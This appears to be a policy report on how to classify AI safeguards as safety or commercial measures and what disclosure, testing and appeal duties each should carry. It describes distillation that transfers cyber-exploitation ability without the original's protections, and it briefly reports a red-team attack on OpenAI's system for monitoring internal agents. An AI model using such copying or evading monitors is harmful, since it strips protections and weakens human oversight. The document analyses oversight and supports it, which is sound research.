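If the rules for a safeguard depend on the harm it targets, someone has to decide which harm that is. For the biology classifier the decision is easy, since a failure could kill people and Anthropic doesn't compete with anyone who makes weapons. The distillation defence and the frontier-development restriction are harder to classify, because developers say that both protect the public, but both also keep something valuable from rivals.

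A developer knows best why it built a safeguard, but it also benefits from how the safeguard is classified. Under the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic could apparently avoid testing the frontier-development restriction by calling the restriction commercial. A safety label helps a developer keep details secret, answer a competition complaint or win government support. Even an honest developer may use both labels for the same safeguard, because it may have both reasons.

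### OpenAI's experiment on copied abilities

The safety argument for a distillation defence is that the copy acquires the original's dangerous abilities but not its protections. The loss of protections is plausible because classifiers are separate programs, so someone who only collects a model's answers doesn't get them. The copy could learn to refuse if its training data included refusals, but a copier can leave those out.

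OpenAI published an experiment on the first step in November 2026. The fullest press account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The teacher model was in the class of GPT-6 Astra and worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two student models started from the same model. OpenAI trained one on what an ordinary user can see, including summaries of the teacher's reasoning, and gave the other the teacher's full, exact reasoning.

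OpenAI then gave both students a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, and tested them on two cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers. The students had different limits for working through a problem, up to about 520,000 tokens (word fragments that models read and write) by a weighted count.

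| Test and conditions | Student trained on visible outputs | Student trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
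| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest budget, full reasoning added 9.8 points to the final ExploitBench score and 7.8 to the SEC-bench Pro score. The teacher model had done only permitted work, but its reasoning made the student model better at exploiting flaws. OpenAI concluded that large amounts of full reasoning can teach skills beyond the original tasks, and that protecting the reasoning can limit how much ability a copier gains.

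After reinforcement learning, the student trained on visible outputs did better on ExploitBench at a small budget of about 16,000 tokens. OKDIARIO reports that the other student led only at the largest budget tested, while Asianet Newsable says its advantage lasted at "higher" budgets. The result at the small budget narrows OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a serious attacker would probably pay for the larger budget.

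The scores also suggest that hiding the reasoning only slows a capable copier down. Before reinforcement learning, full reasoning had given the second student a lead of 11.8 points on SEC-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning then raised the first student's score by 29.1 points. By the end, the first student reached about 73% of the second's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. A developer with good training methods could therefore build a fairly capable model from visible outputs. It may not need to query the original model, since distillers also buy logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

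The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI says it will test others. No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. The reported scores measure only ability, not whether either student would help with an attack that the teacher would refuse, so the second step of the safety argument still lacks a published test.

We also can't infer from the result which motive matters more to OpenAI. Reasoning that teaches a student model to exploit software flaws probably also teaches it to program, which is an ability a competitor can sell. A company that cared only about revenue would therefore have just as much reason to hide that reasoning.

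### The business case against copying

The business motive is easy to understand. Tom's Hardware observes that American developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and don't want a Chinese company to extract the value and release it for anyone to use. When DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared in early 2025, investors worried that distillation would leave the leading developers without a lasting advantage, according to aicopyright's *distilling the arguments down*.

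OpenAI's revised usage policy took effect the day the company published the experiment. According to 日本時事新聞, the policy forbids customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to build a replacement for those models. The ban covers creating training data or tasks, grading answers and selecting data, even on another company's behalf.

That rule depends on whether the new model would replace OpenAI's, so it would block a competitor with excellent safeguards but allow a careless customer to build a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products. Other rules might still stop that customer. The same policy separately bans attempts to extract protected reasoning, which fits the safety argument better because the ban applies whether or not the person is a competitor.

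Some researchers regard distillation as ordinary practice. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls it an industry-standard technique and says that using closed models for it has always been a grey area. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models he helped build at the research institute Ai2 learned from a mix of open and closed models. Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI also revealed that his company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about this, Musk began by saying that AI companies generally distill.

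If Lambert is right, developers have a weaker claim that distillation is theft. But a common practice can still be dangerous, and the safety argument applies to any copy that gains dangerous abilities without adequate protections, even one made with permission. A developer that takes this argument seriously should therefore also care how well its paying customers protect the models they distill. Permission can still reduce the risk, because the developer can check the customer and decide what to share.

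### Two descriptions of one restriction

The Fable 5 system card describes Anthropic's frontier-development restriction in two ways. Section 1.5 lists it with the biology, cyber and distillation classifiers as new safeguards that "enable us to safely release" the model. Anthropic's stated reasons for the restriction are the risk of helping less well-protected rivals and a broader worry about speeding up AI development overall.

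In section 7.6, on model welfare, Anthropic calls the initial version of the restriction one of its "competitive use safeguards", a name that classifies it by whom it stops rather than by the harm it prevents.

The phrase "competitive use" in a heading is weak evidence of motive. Different teams may have written the two sections, and the phrase may be short for uses that the terms of service forbid. But Anthropic probably didn't leave it in by oversight, because it edited section 7.6 when it revised the card in June.

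Even in section 1.5, Anthropic combines the two motives. It cites its contractual ban on competing models and adds that classifiers avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This argument is reasonable, because a company willing to break a contract might also be careless about safety. But it identifies dangerous developers by a commercial rule that a competitor with strong safeguards would also break.

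For the risk itself, section 1.5 refers to section 6.1 of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). That section, "Acceleration dynamics", is about a page long and comes under "cross-cutting content", not under any of the four categories of catastrophic risk that have their own full sections. The closest of those categories is automated research, where Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, as "very low". It even expected other leading AI developers to use the model.

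Fable 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic could have had good reason to become more cautious by June. The original description of the restriction, which Willison preserved, began with the ability of recent models "to accelerate their own development". Still, the February report doesn't show that Anthropic already saw helping competitors as a danger comparable to biological weapons.

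Both motives may be sincere, as Mowshowitz allows in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic might find it hard to separate them, because it argues in the February report that its continued AI development benefits society by "keeping our company in position" to do useful things, such as making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI. If Anthropic believes this, it can sincerely regard protecting its lead as a way to make AI safer.

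That belief also makes Anthropic's safety label less useful, because nearly anything that helps the company compete would count as a safety measure, including a ban on using Claude to build a better chatbot. A regulator would have to share Anthropic's view of its own importance to accept that classification, and a competitor could make the same argument about itself.

### Four tests

Four tests can help classify a safeguard without establishing its developer's motives. They don't come from any law or published standard.

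One way to classify a safeguard that serves both safety and business is by whom its failure would harm. If the biology or cyber classifier fails, an attacker can use the model's answer directly against other people. If a distillation defence fails, the public is harmed only if whoever copies the model trains a capable one, leaves out adequate protections and lets someone misuse it. If the frontier-development restriction fails, several further events must also happen before anyone outside Anthropic is hurt. The eventual harm may still be large, but each extra step needs evidence.

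**Would a neutral body impose it?** A body that gains nothing from the developer's sales would probably require biology and cyber classifiers, since the new AI laws already cover those harms, but it might have chosen a narrower biology classifier than the one Fable 5 launched with.

According to CNAS, a White House memorandum of 23 April found that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has recommended ways to detect and prevent distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, calls the industry's own defences necessary but insufficient, partly because distilled models might have military uses.

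The US government favors American companies over Chinese ones, even if it may be neutral between Anthropic and OpenAI, so its support is better evidence of a national interest than of a danger to the public everywhere. A body concerned only with safety would probably protect models with dangerous abilities and care little about someone copying a chatbot's writing style.

A neutral body seems unlikely to impose the frontier-development restriction in its current form. If it were worried about the overall pace of AI development, it would also want to limit Anthropic's own use of Claude for research, and if it were worried about careless developers, it would want a way to exempt careful ones.

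One test is whether the safeguard restricts everyone who poses the risk or mainly competitors. The biology and cyber classifiers apply to everyone except vetted users. The distillation classifier can apply to anyone who tries to extract reasoning, but the contract terms and regional blocks apply mainly to competitors and to customers in particular countries.

The frontier-development restriction does worst on this test. It applies to Anthropic's customers, while Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively internally before releasing it. The restriction also seems to have no exemption for competitors that can show their safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic could reply that it can't inspect a rival's safeguards, and that its safety policy sets separate conditions for its own work. Those are fair practical points, but Anthropic would still be judging its own research while excluding everyone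 else's.

**Does evidence support the claimed harm?** Expert tests support the case for the biology classifier, and both tests and real misuse support the one for the cyber classifier. OpenAI's experiment gives some support to the distillation argument, but only to the claim that ability transfers.

The evidence for the frontier-development restriction is harder to judge. Anthropic is uncertain how severe the risk is, and it hasn't published a measurement of how much Fable 5 would help a competitor. CNAS notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If that claim is true, AI can already speed up a competitor's work, but the competitor may not need Fable 5 to do it.

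METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's February case on automated research did not adequately support the "very low" risk rating. That makes Anthropic's reassurance less reliable, but it doesn't show that the risk was high, and the section METR reviewed is not the one Anthropic cited for the restriction.

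The table applies the tests to the four examples.

| Test | Biology classifier | Cyber classifier | Distillation defence | Frontier-development restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does a failure harm? | Potential victims of a weapon | Owners and users of attacked systems | The developer first; the public if the copy is dangerous and poorly protected | Anthropic's market position; the public if a rival builds a dangerous system sooner |
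| Would a neutral body impose it? | Yes, though perhaps more narrowly | Yes, though perhaps more narrowly | Probably for dangerous abilities; less likely for ordinary copying | Unlikely in its present form |
| Does it bind everyone who poses the risk? | Mostly; vetted users are exempt | Mostly; vetted users are exempt | Partly; extraction classifiers can bind anyone, but contract terms target competitors | No; it leaves out Anthropic and has no known exemption for careful rivals |
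| Does evidence support the claimed harm? | Considerable evidence from expert testing | Strong evidence from tests and real misuse | Some evidence that abilities transfer; little on lost protections | Plausible, but Anthropic calls the severity uncertain |
| Classification | Misuse safeguard | Misuse safeguard | Mixed-purpose; some parts mainly commercial | Mixed-purpose, with a large commercial element |

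Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because a very severe and well-documented harm could justify a safeguard that mostly affects rivals, for example if only two companies could cause it. The third test is probably the most useful for exposing a commercial motive, because anyone can compare the people a safeguard restricts with the people who pose the stated risk. The second test is the most speculative, since it requires guessing what a hypothetical regulator would do.

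The classification can also change. If independent researchers showed that distilled models regularly helped with attacks the originals refused, distillation defences would look much more like misuse safeguards. The frontier-development restriction would too if Anthropic exempted well-protected rivals and placed comparable limits on its own research.

### How could developers game the classification?

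Suppose the rules required outside testing for misuse safeguards, and required developers to tell users when a commercial safeguard was triggered. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing would classify a safeguard with both purposes as commercial, while one that wanted to avoid telling users would emphasise its safety purpose. A developer could also describe the same safeguard differently to regulators and investors, and both descriptions could be true.

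A developer could make a business restriction harder to spot by bundling it with a safety restriction. For example, one "high-risk computing" classifier could block both requests for software exploits and requests for help with training a competing model, and the developer could defend the entire classifier with evidence about cyberattacks. A reviewer should therefore classify each category of blocked request separately, even if one program detects them all. Reviewers should also separate the bans in OpenAI's usage policy on building a replacement model and on extracting reasoning, because the two have different justifications.

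Developers also control much of the evidence. OpenAI designed, ran and published the transfer experiment, including a result that weakened its case. A less candid company could publish only the results that supported its preferred label. The safety argument can also bring political benefits. In the same document as the experiment, OpenAI supported stricter export controls on chips and legislation to let the US government identify and sanction foreign actors that extract American models' abilities. Congress should want an independent replication before giving the experiment much weight in decisions about these measures.

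One reply to the gaming problem is to apply the stricter duty at each layer of disclosure and review when classification is uncertain. The frontier-development restriction would then need both the clear public description and trigger notice appropriate to a commercial safeguard and the confidential testing appropriate to a misuse safeguard. Anthropic could move to a lighter duty by producing evidence, but not by relabeling the safeguard.

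Some details, such as a distillation defence's detection rules, could help an attacker. For these, the stricter duty would mean closer confidential review rather than publication. The reviewer would also need to decide what counts as uncertain, preferably after hearing from both the developer and the people the safeguard blocks.

If uncertain cases faced the duties for both kinds of safeguard by default, developers would have to spend more time and money, and some might drop a useful precaution to avoid the extra duties. Limiting outside testing to large developers would reduce that problem. But developers can find some safety argument for almost any commercial safeguard. If a weak argument were enough to make a case uncertain, most commercial safeguards would face both sets of duties, and the harm-based standard would differ little from a single standard for all safeguards.

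## What would different standards require of the same four safeguards?

Classifying a safeguard matters only if different classes carry different duties. Those duties could follow one of three broad approaches. A single standard would treat every safeguard alike. A severity standard would require more disclosure and review as the possible harm from a failure grows. A common minimum would require developers to disclose the existence and scope of every safeguard and give notice when one is triggered. Only the amount of technical detail they share and who reviews it would vary.

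### Who supports each design

Nobody appears to have proposed a single standard in full, so the one compared here was constructed for this report. It borrows from a report for the Mozilla Foundation. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) recommended in general terms that developers enforce their usage rules transparently and hear appeals. The full standard would also require developers, for every safeguard, to publish error rates, let an outside tester examine the classifier and report to one regulator with the power to order changes.

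The severity standard has powerful supporters. In June, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. He wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The Frontier Model Forum describes a milder version, in which a model that crosses a capability threshold needs extra protections and its developer assesses whether they work.

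Both proposals grade models rather than safeguards. They could easily be extended to safeguards, since a dangerous model is only as safe as the classifier in front of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since outlined legislation under five headings, none of which refers to customers: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall.

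The common minimum is also a construction, but part of it follows *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025). The paper starts from the promise companies made in Seoul to weigh commercial sensitivity and risk against the benefit to society, and then divides information by audience. For example, a company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government exactly what protections it has.

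Belfield writes about training runs, so applying the idea to safeguards is an extension. For most items, Belfield lists the commercial cost and the public benefit and concludes that someone must weigh them, but leaves the hardest part open by not saying who should do so or which should take priority.

Anthropic gives similar reasons for dividing information by audience in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows more to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

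The table shows what each design would require. Developers could always disclose more.

| Design and safeguard | Affected user | Public | Outside tester | Government | Who could order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single standard:** all four | Trigger notice and appeal | Scope, error rates, summary of tests | Detection rules and samples of flagged requests | Full report on every safeguard | One AI regulator |
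| **Severity standard:** biology classifier | Nothing | Summary of risks and tests | Classifier, and the model without it | Full test results | Safety agency, which could also block the model |
| **Severity standard:** cyber classifier | Nothing | Summary for attacks above the threshold | As for biology, above the threshold | Full results above the threshold | Safety agency, above the threshold |
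| **Severity standard:** distillation defence | Nothing | Nothing, unless copying counts as a severe risk | The same | The same | Usually the developer, subject to general law |
| **Severity standard:** frontier-development restriction | Nothing | Summary, if the restriction counts as protection against automated research | How much the model speeds up research, on the same condition | Test results, on the same condition | Safety agency, on the same condition |
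| **Common minimum:** biology classifier | Trigger notice | Broad fields covered | Classifier, and the model without it | Full technical report | Biosecurity agency |
| **Common minimum:** cyber classifier | Trigger notice | Detailed list of uses covered | Classifier, and the model without it | Full technical report | Cyber agency |
| **Common minimum:** distillation defence | Trigger notice and appeal | Uses covered, totals of bans and successful appeals | Detection rules and samples of flagged accounts | Totals, and evidence about dangerous copies | Appeal body for one case; consumer or competition authority for the rule |
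| **Common minimum:** frontier-development restriction | Trigger notice, or a public statement if training removed the ability for everyone | Subjects covered and expected performance | Samples of flagged requests and tests of how much the model helps | Internal reasons for the restriction | Competition authority, with advice from a security agency |

Under the severity standard, a developer could repeat Anthropic's hidden June restriction without breaking the rules. If automated research counted as a severe risk, an agency would learn much about the restriction, but the machine-learning student whose answers got worse would still not be told about it.

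### What embedded evaluators can see

All three designs depend on outsiders who can see what the public can't. The most ambitious arrangement so far embeds evaluators in a company with roughly an employee's access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to this in September. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models and their training are producing the intended behaviour. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can also check whether a company follows the safeguard practices it claims to.

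Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal access at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. METR had a weaker role when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report.

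SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights afterwards. The specialists best placed to judge the risk the biology classifier addresses therefore currently have the weakest publication rights.

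METR's six evaluators can't see customer data. That protects privacy, but nobody can tell whether a distillation classifier wrongly flagged a customer without reading what the customer sent, and an appeal body would need the customer's consent to read it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that model architecture is also off limits, because the evaluators may work for other companies too and Anthropic fears leaks. A reviewer can probably judge most false positives without knowing the architecture.

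On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, not the safeguards that customers encounter. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, and that they have much less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

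Close access turns up real problems. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR can only publish its criticism, not require a fix. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks fails on this point, because a bank supervisor represents an authority that can order the bank to change.

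Money is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the consulting company Accenture will test safeguards, among other things, and admits that no settled system exists for funding such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, which cites an open letter from evaluators against such ties. An evaluator that profits from selling Claude might still test a biology classifier well, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether Anthropic treats its rivals fairly.

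Most academics will never be embedded with an AI developer and have to study models through ordinary accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers chose whom to admit to their research programmes, which let them favour less commercially threatening work. Researchers who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material lost several paid accounts without a refund. The 2024 report proposed an independent intermediary to decide who gets access.

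It also describes a public testing event in 2023 for which several developers supplied connections to their models that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. Similar test accounts would let academics safely measure a distillation classifier's false positives, because the classifier would record its decisions without suspending anyone.

### A wrongly flagged customer appeals

In this invented example, a developer operating under the common minimum is about to release a model with a new distillation classifier.

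Before release, the developer gives an independent reviewer the detection rules, the blocking threshold and a sample of the traffic it used to set both. The reviewer tests the classifier on simulated distillation campaigns and on ordinary bulk work, such as translating documents and running evaluations.

On release day, the developer publishes the classifier's scope. The classifier covers attempts to extract hidden reasoning and the mass collection of answers to train a competing model, but not evaluations. The developer also names the reviewer and says how long the tests lasted. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to consider this kind of information commercially sensitive, since they already name outside testers in system cards.

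Three weeks later, a university team starts sending 40,000 similar prompts from 12 accounts to measure how reliably the model explains statistical results. After 6,000 prompts, the classifier blocks the requests and suspends the accounts. The notice gives the category (distillation), the consequence and a way to appeal, but not whether the volume, the wording or the links between accounts caused the block.

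An employee from outside the sales and model-building teams hears the appeal within five working days. The team that appealed submits its study plan and agrees to let the employee read its prompts. Meanwhile, the developer restores the accounts with a low daily limit, so the team can do some work but a real distiller would collect very little.

The developer might instead accept that this is an evaluation but uphold the block because the team plans to publish the model's answers and a rival could train on them. The dispute would then be about what the rule means rather than about a classifier's mistake.

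The team appeals to an independent body, which sees the prompts and the confidential detection rules. The body finds that the published scope does not cover releasing answers as a dataset, and it orders the developer to restore full access. The developer could then rewrite the rule to cover such datasets. Whether that is allowed depends on competition and consumer law, so the appeal body refers the question to the authorities, which can consider everyone the new rule would affect.

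Besides regaining access, the team should get back anything it paid for blocked requests. If the developer has warned other AI companies about the accounts, it has to send them a correction. Belfield suggests that competitors could exchange sensitive security information through a third party or a government process, and corrections could use the same channel. The case also goes into the published total of successful appeals, so other customers can see whether complaining is worthwhile.

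Attackers can appeal too. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged about 1,000 innocent users and 99 attackers. If 2% of the innocent users and 20% of the attackers appealed, each group would file about 20 appeals. An appeal body will therefore need evidence of each appellant's identity and purpose. A university can supply that easily, but an independent researcher or a new startup may struggle.

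The university team would do much worse under a severity standard. Unless the regulator treated copying as a severe risk, the developer would owe the team no notice, reason or appeal, so the team would have to rely on its contract. Under the single standard, the team would get the same notice and a similar appeal, but its case would go to a general AI regulator that also had to supervise biology classifiers.

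### The precedent of software flaws

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a security flaw in software. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and then both publish. If the company misses a deadline, the researcher can publish anyway. The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks follows this model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also borrows from cybersecurity the idea that a developer should have a duty to fix flaws.

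Deadlines seem to get flaws fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to fix them. By its own count, companies fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) it reported under that deadline from 2019 to 2021, and the average fix time fell from about 80 days to 52 over that period. An earlier study by the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given time.

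A fix helps only those who install it. In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw whose fix had been public for about two months. AI developers have an advantage because they run their classifiers themselves and can update them for every customer at once.

The comparison with software flaws is reasonable for a jailbreak of the cyber classifier, but not for a false positive. People usually agree that a software flaw is a flaw, but a developer may insist that it meant to block a particular request, and a deadline can't settle that disagreement. False positives also require less secrecy, because a list of harmless biology questions that a classifier blocks would give an attacker very little help. Users could normally publish such a list immediately.

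The comparison is weakest for the frontier-development restriction. If Anthropic deliberately blocks a careful rival, there is nothing to patch.

### The precedent of dual-use biology

Since 2012, the US government has required extra oversight of some of the dual-use biological research it funds, meaning legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. The original policy covered projects that involved both one of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. The funder and the institution had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk of each project, including how to communicate the results. This is a severity standard, because a list of serious hazards triggers the extra review.

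The dispute that preceded the policy shows how hard it is to share information with some people and withhold it from others. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two teams remove key details from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. No workable system existed for sharing those details with scientists who had good reason to see them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after the teams revised the papers, and journals published both that year. A developer that keeps its biology classifier's rules secret has the same problem unless it has already chosen and vetted the people who may see them.

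The government has also struggled to say which projects need review. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rules for the riskiest pathogen research lacked a clear standard for referring projects to a higher level of review. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. AI regulators should expect similar trouble defining a phrase like "severe harm".

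The precedent of biological oversight fits the biology classifier best, because both address the same danger and rely on experts seeing confidential details. But the government can stop funding a university laboratory that breaks the rules, while AI companies raise most of their money privately. Biological oversight also differs in that scientists know when they are under review and can argue back. Its reviewers never had to consider whether a laboratory was blocking experiments to hold back a competitor, so it offers no guidance on the frontier-development restriction.

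### What each design would cost and how it could fail

A single standard would use the most expert time, because reviewers would test a defence that stops rivals from copying a chatbot's writing style as thoroughly as one that stops people from making weapons. Good testing is already difficult. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers warn that results are often a poor guide to how a system behaves outside the test.

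A single standard would also probably suit few of the safeguards. If regulators limited public detail to what is safe for biology, machine-learning researchers would learn too little about the frontier-development restriction, but requiring enough detail for those researchers could expose the biology classifier's rules. Supporters of a single standard have to explain why protecting one company's revenue deserves as much outside attention as preventing mass deaths. They can fairly reply that under one rule, developers couldn't get lighter requirements by relabeling the harm a safeguard targets.

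The severity standard directs expert time to safeguards whose failure could kill people, but someone has to pay for capability tests and for an agency that understands them. Releases might also have to wait for results. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports requiring tests and audits but doubts they would constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate safety policy.

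The most likely failure is that commercial safeguards go uncovered, and the largest developers have little reason to fix this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the terms of regulation when his company leads the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is writing about the pace of AI development, but the objection also applies to a severity standard designed by leading developers, which would leave them free to decide how to treat their rivals.

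The severity of a harm is a good guide to how strong a safeguard should be and how closely experts should test it, but it doesn't explain why someone wrongly flagged should have no right to know. Supporters of the severity standard could answer that consumer and competition law already protects customers, but customers who aren't notified may never discover they have anything to complain about.

The main drawback of a common minimum is that visible safeguards can delay launches or block more harmless requests. An appeal body for commercial safeguards would also cost money, though it could start with a small staff if few customers appealed.

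Developers could meet the minimum while disclosing little. A published scope such as "we limit certain competitive uses" would tell a researcher almost nothing, and a notice such as "this request may violate our policies" would be little better. A developer could also move more of its limits into training, which would require a public statement but no trigger notice. The reviewer would then have to check that the model lacked the restricted ability for all users.

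The strongest objection is that this design still classifies safeguards by harm, because someone has to choose the reviewer. The four classification tests can help, but developers and customers will disagree about mixed-purpose safeguards. Using two reviewers costs more and can produce conflicting orders. But a wrong choice would do less damage than under a severity standard, because even if the case went to an agency with the wrong expertise, the affected user would still know that a safeguard had acted.
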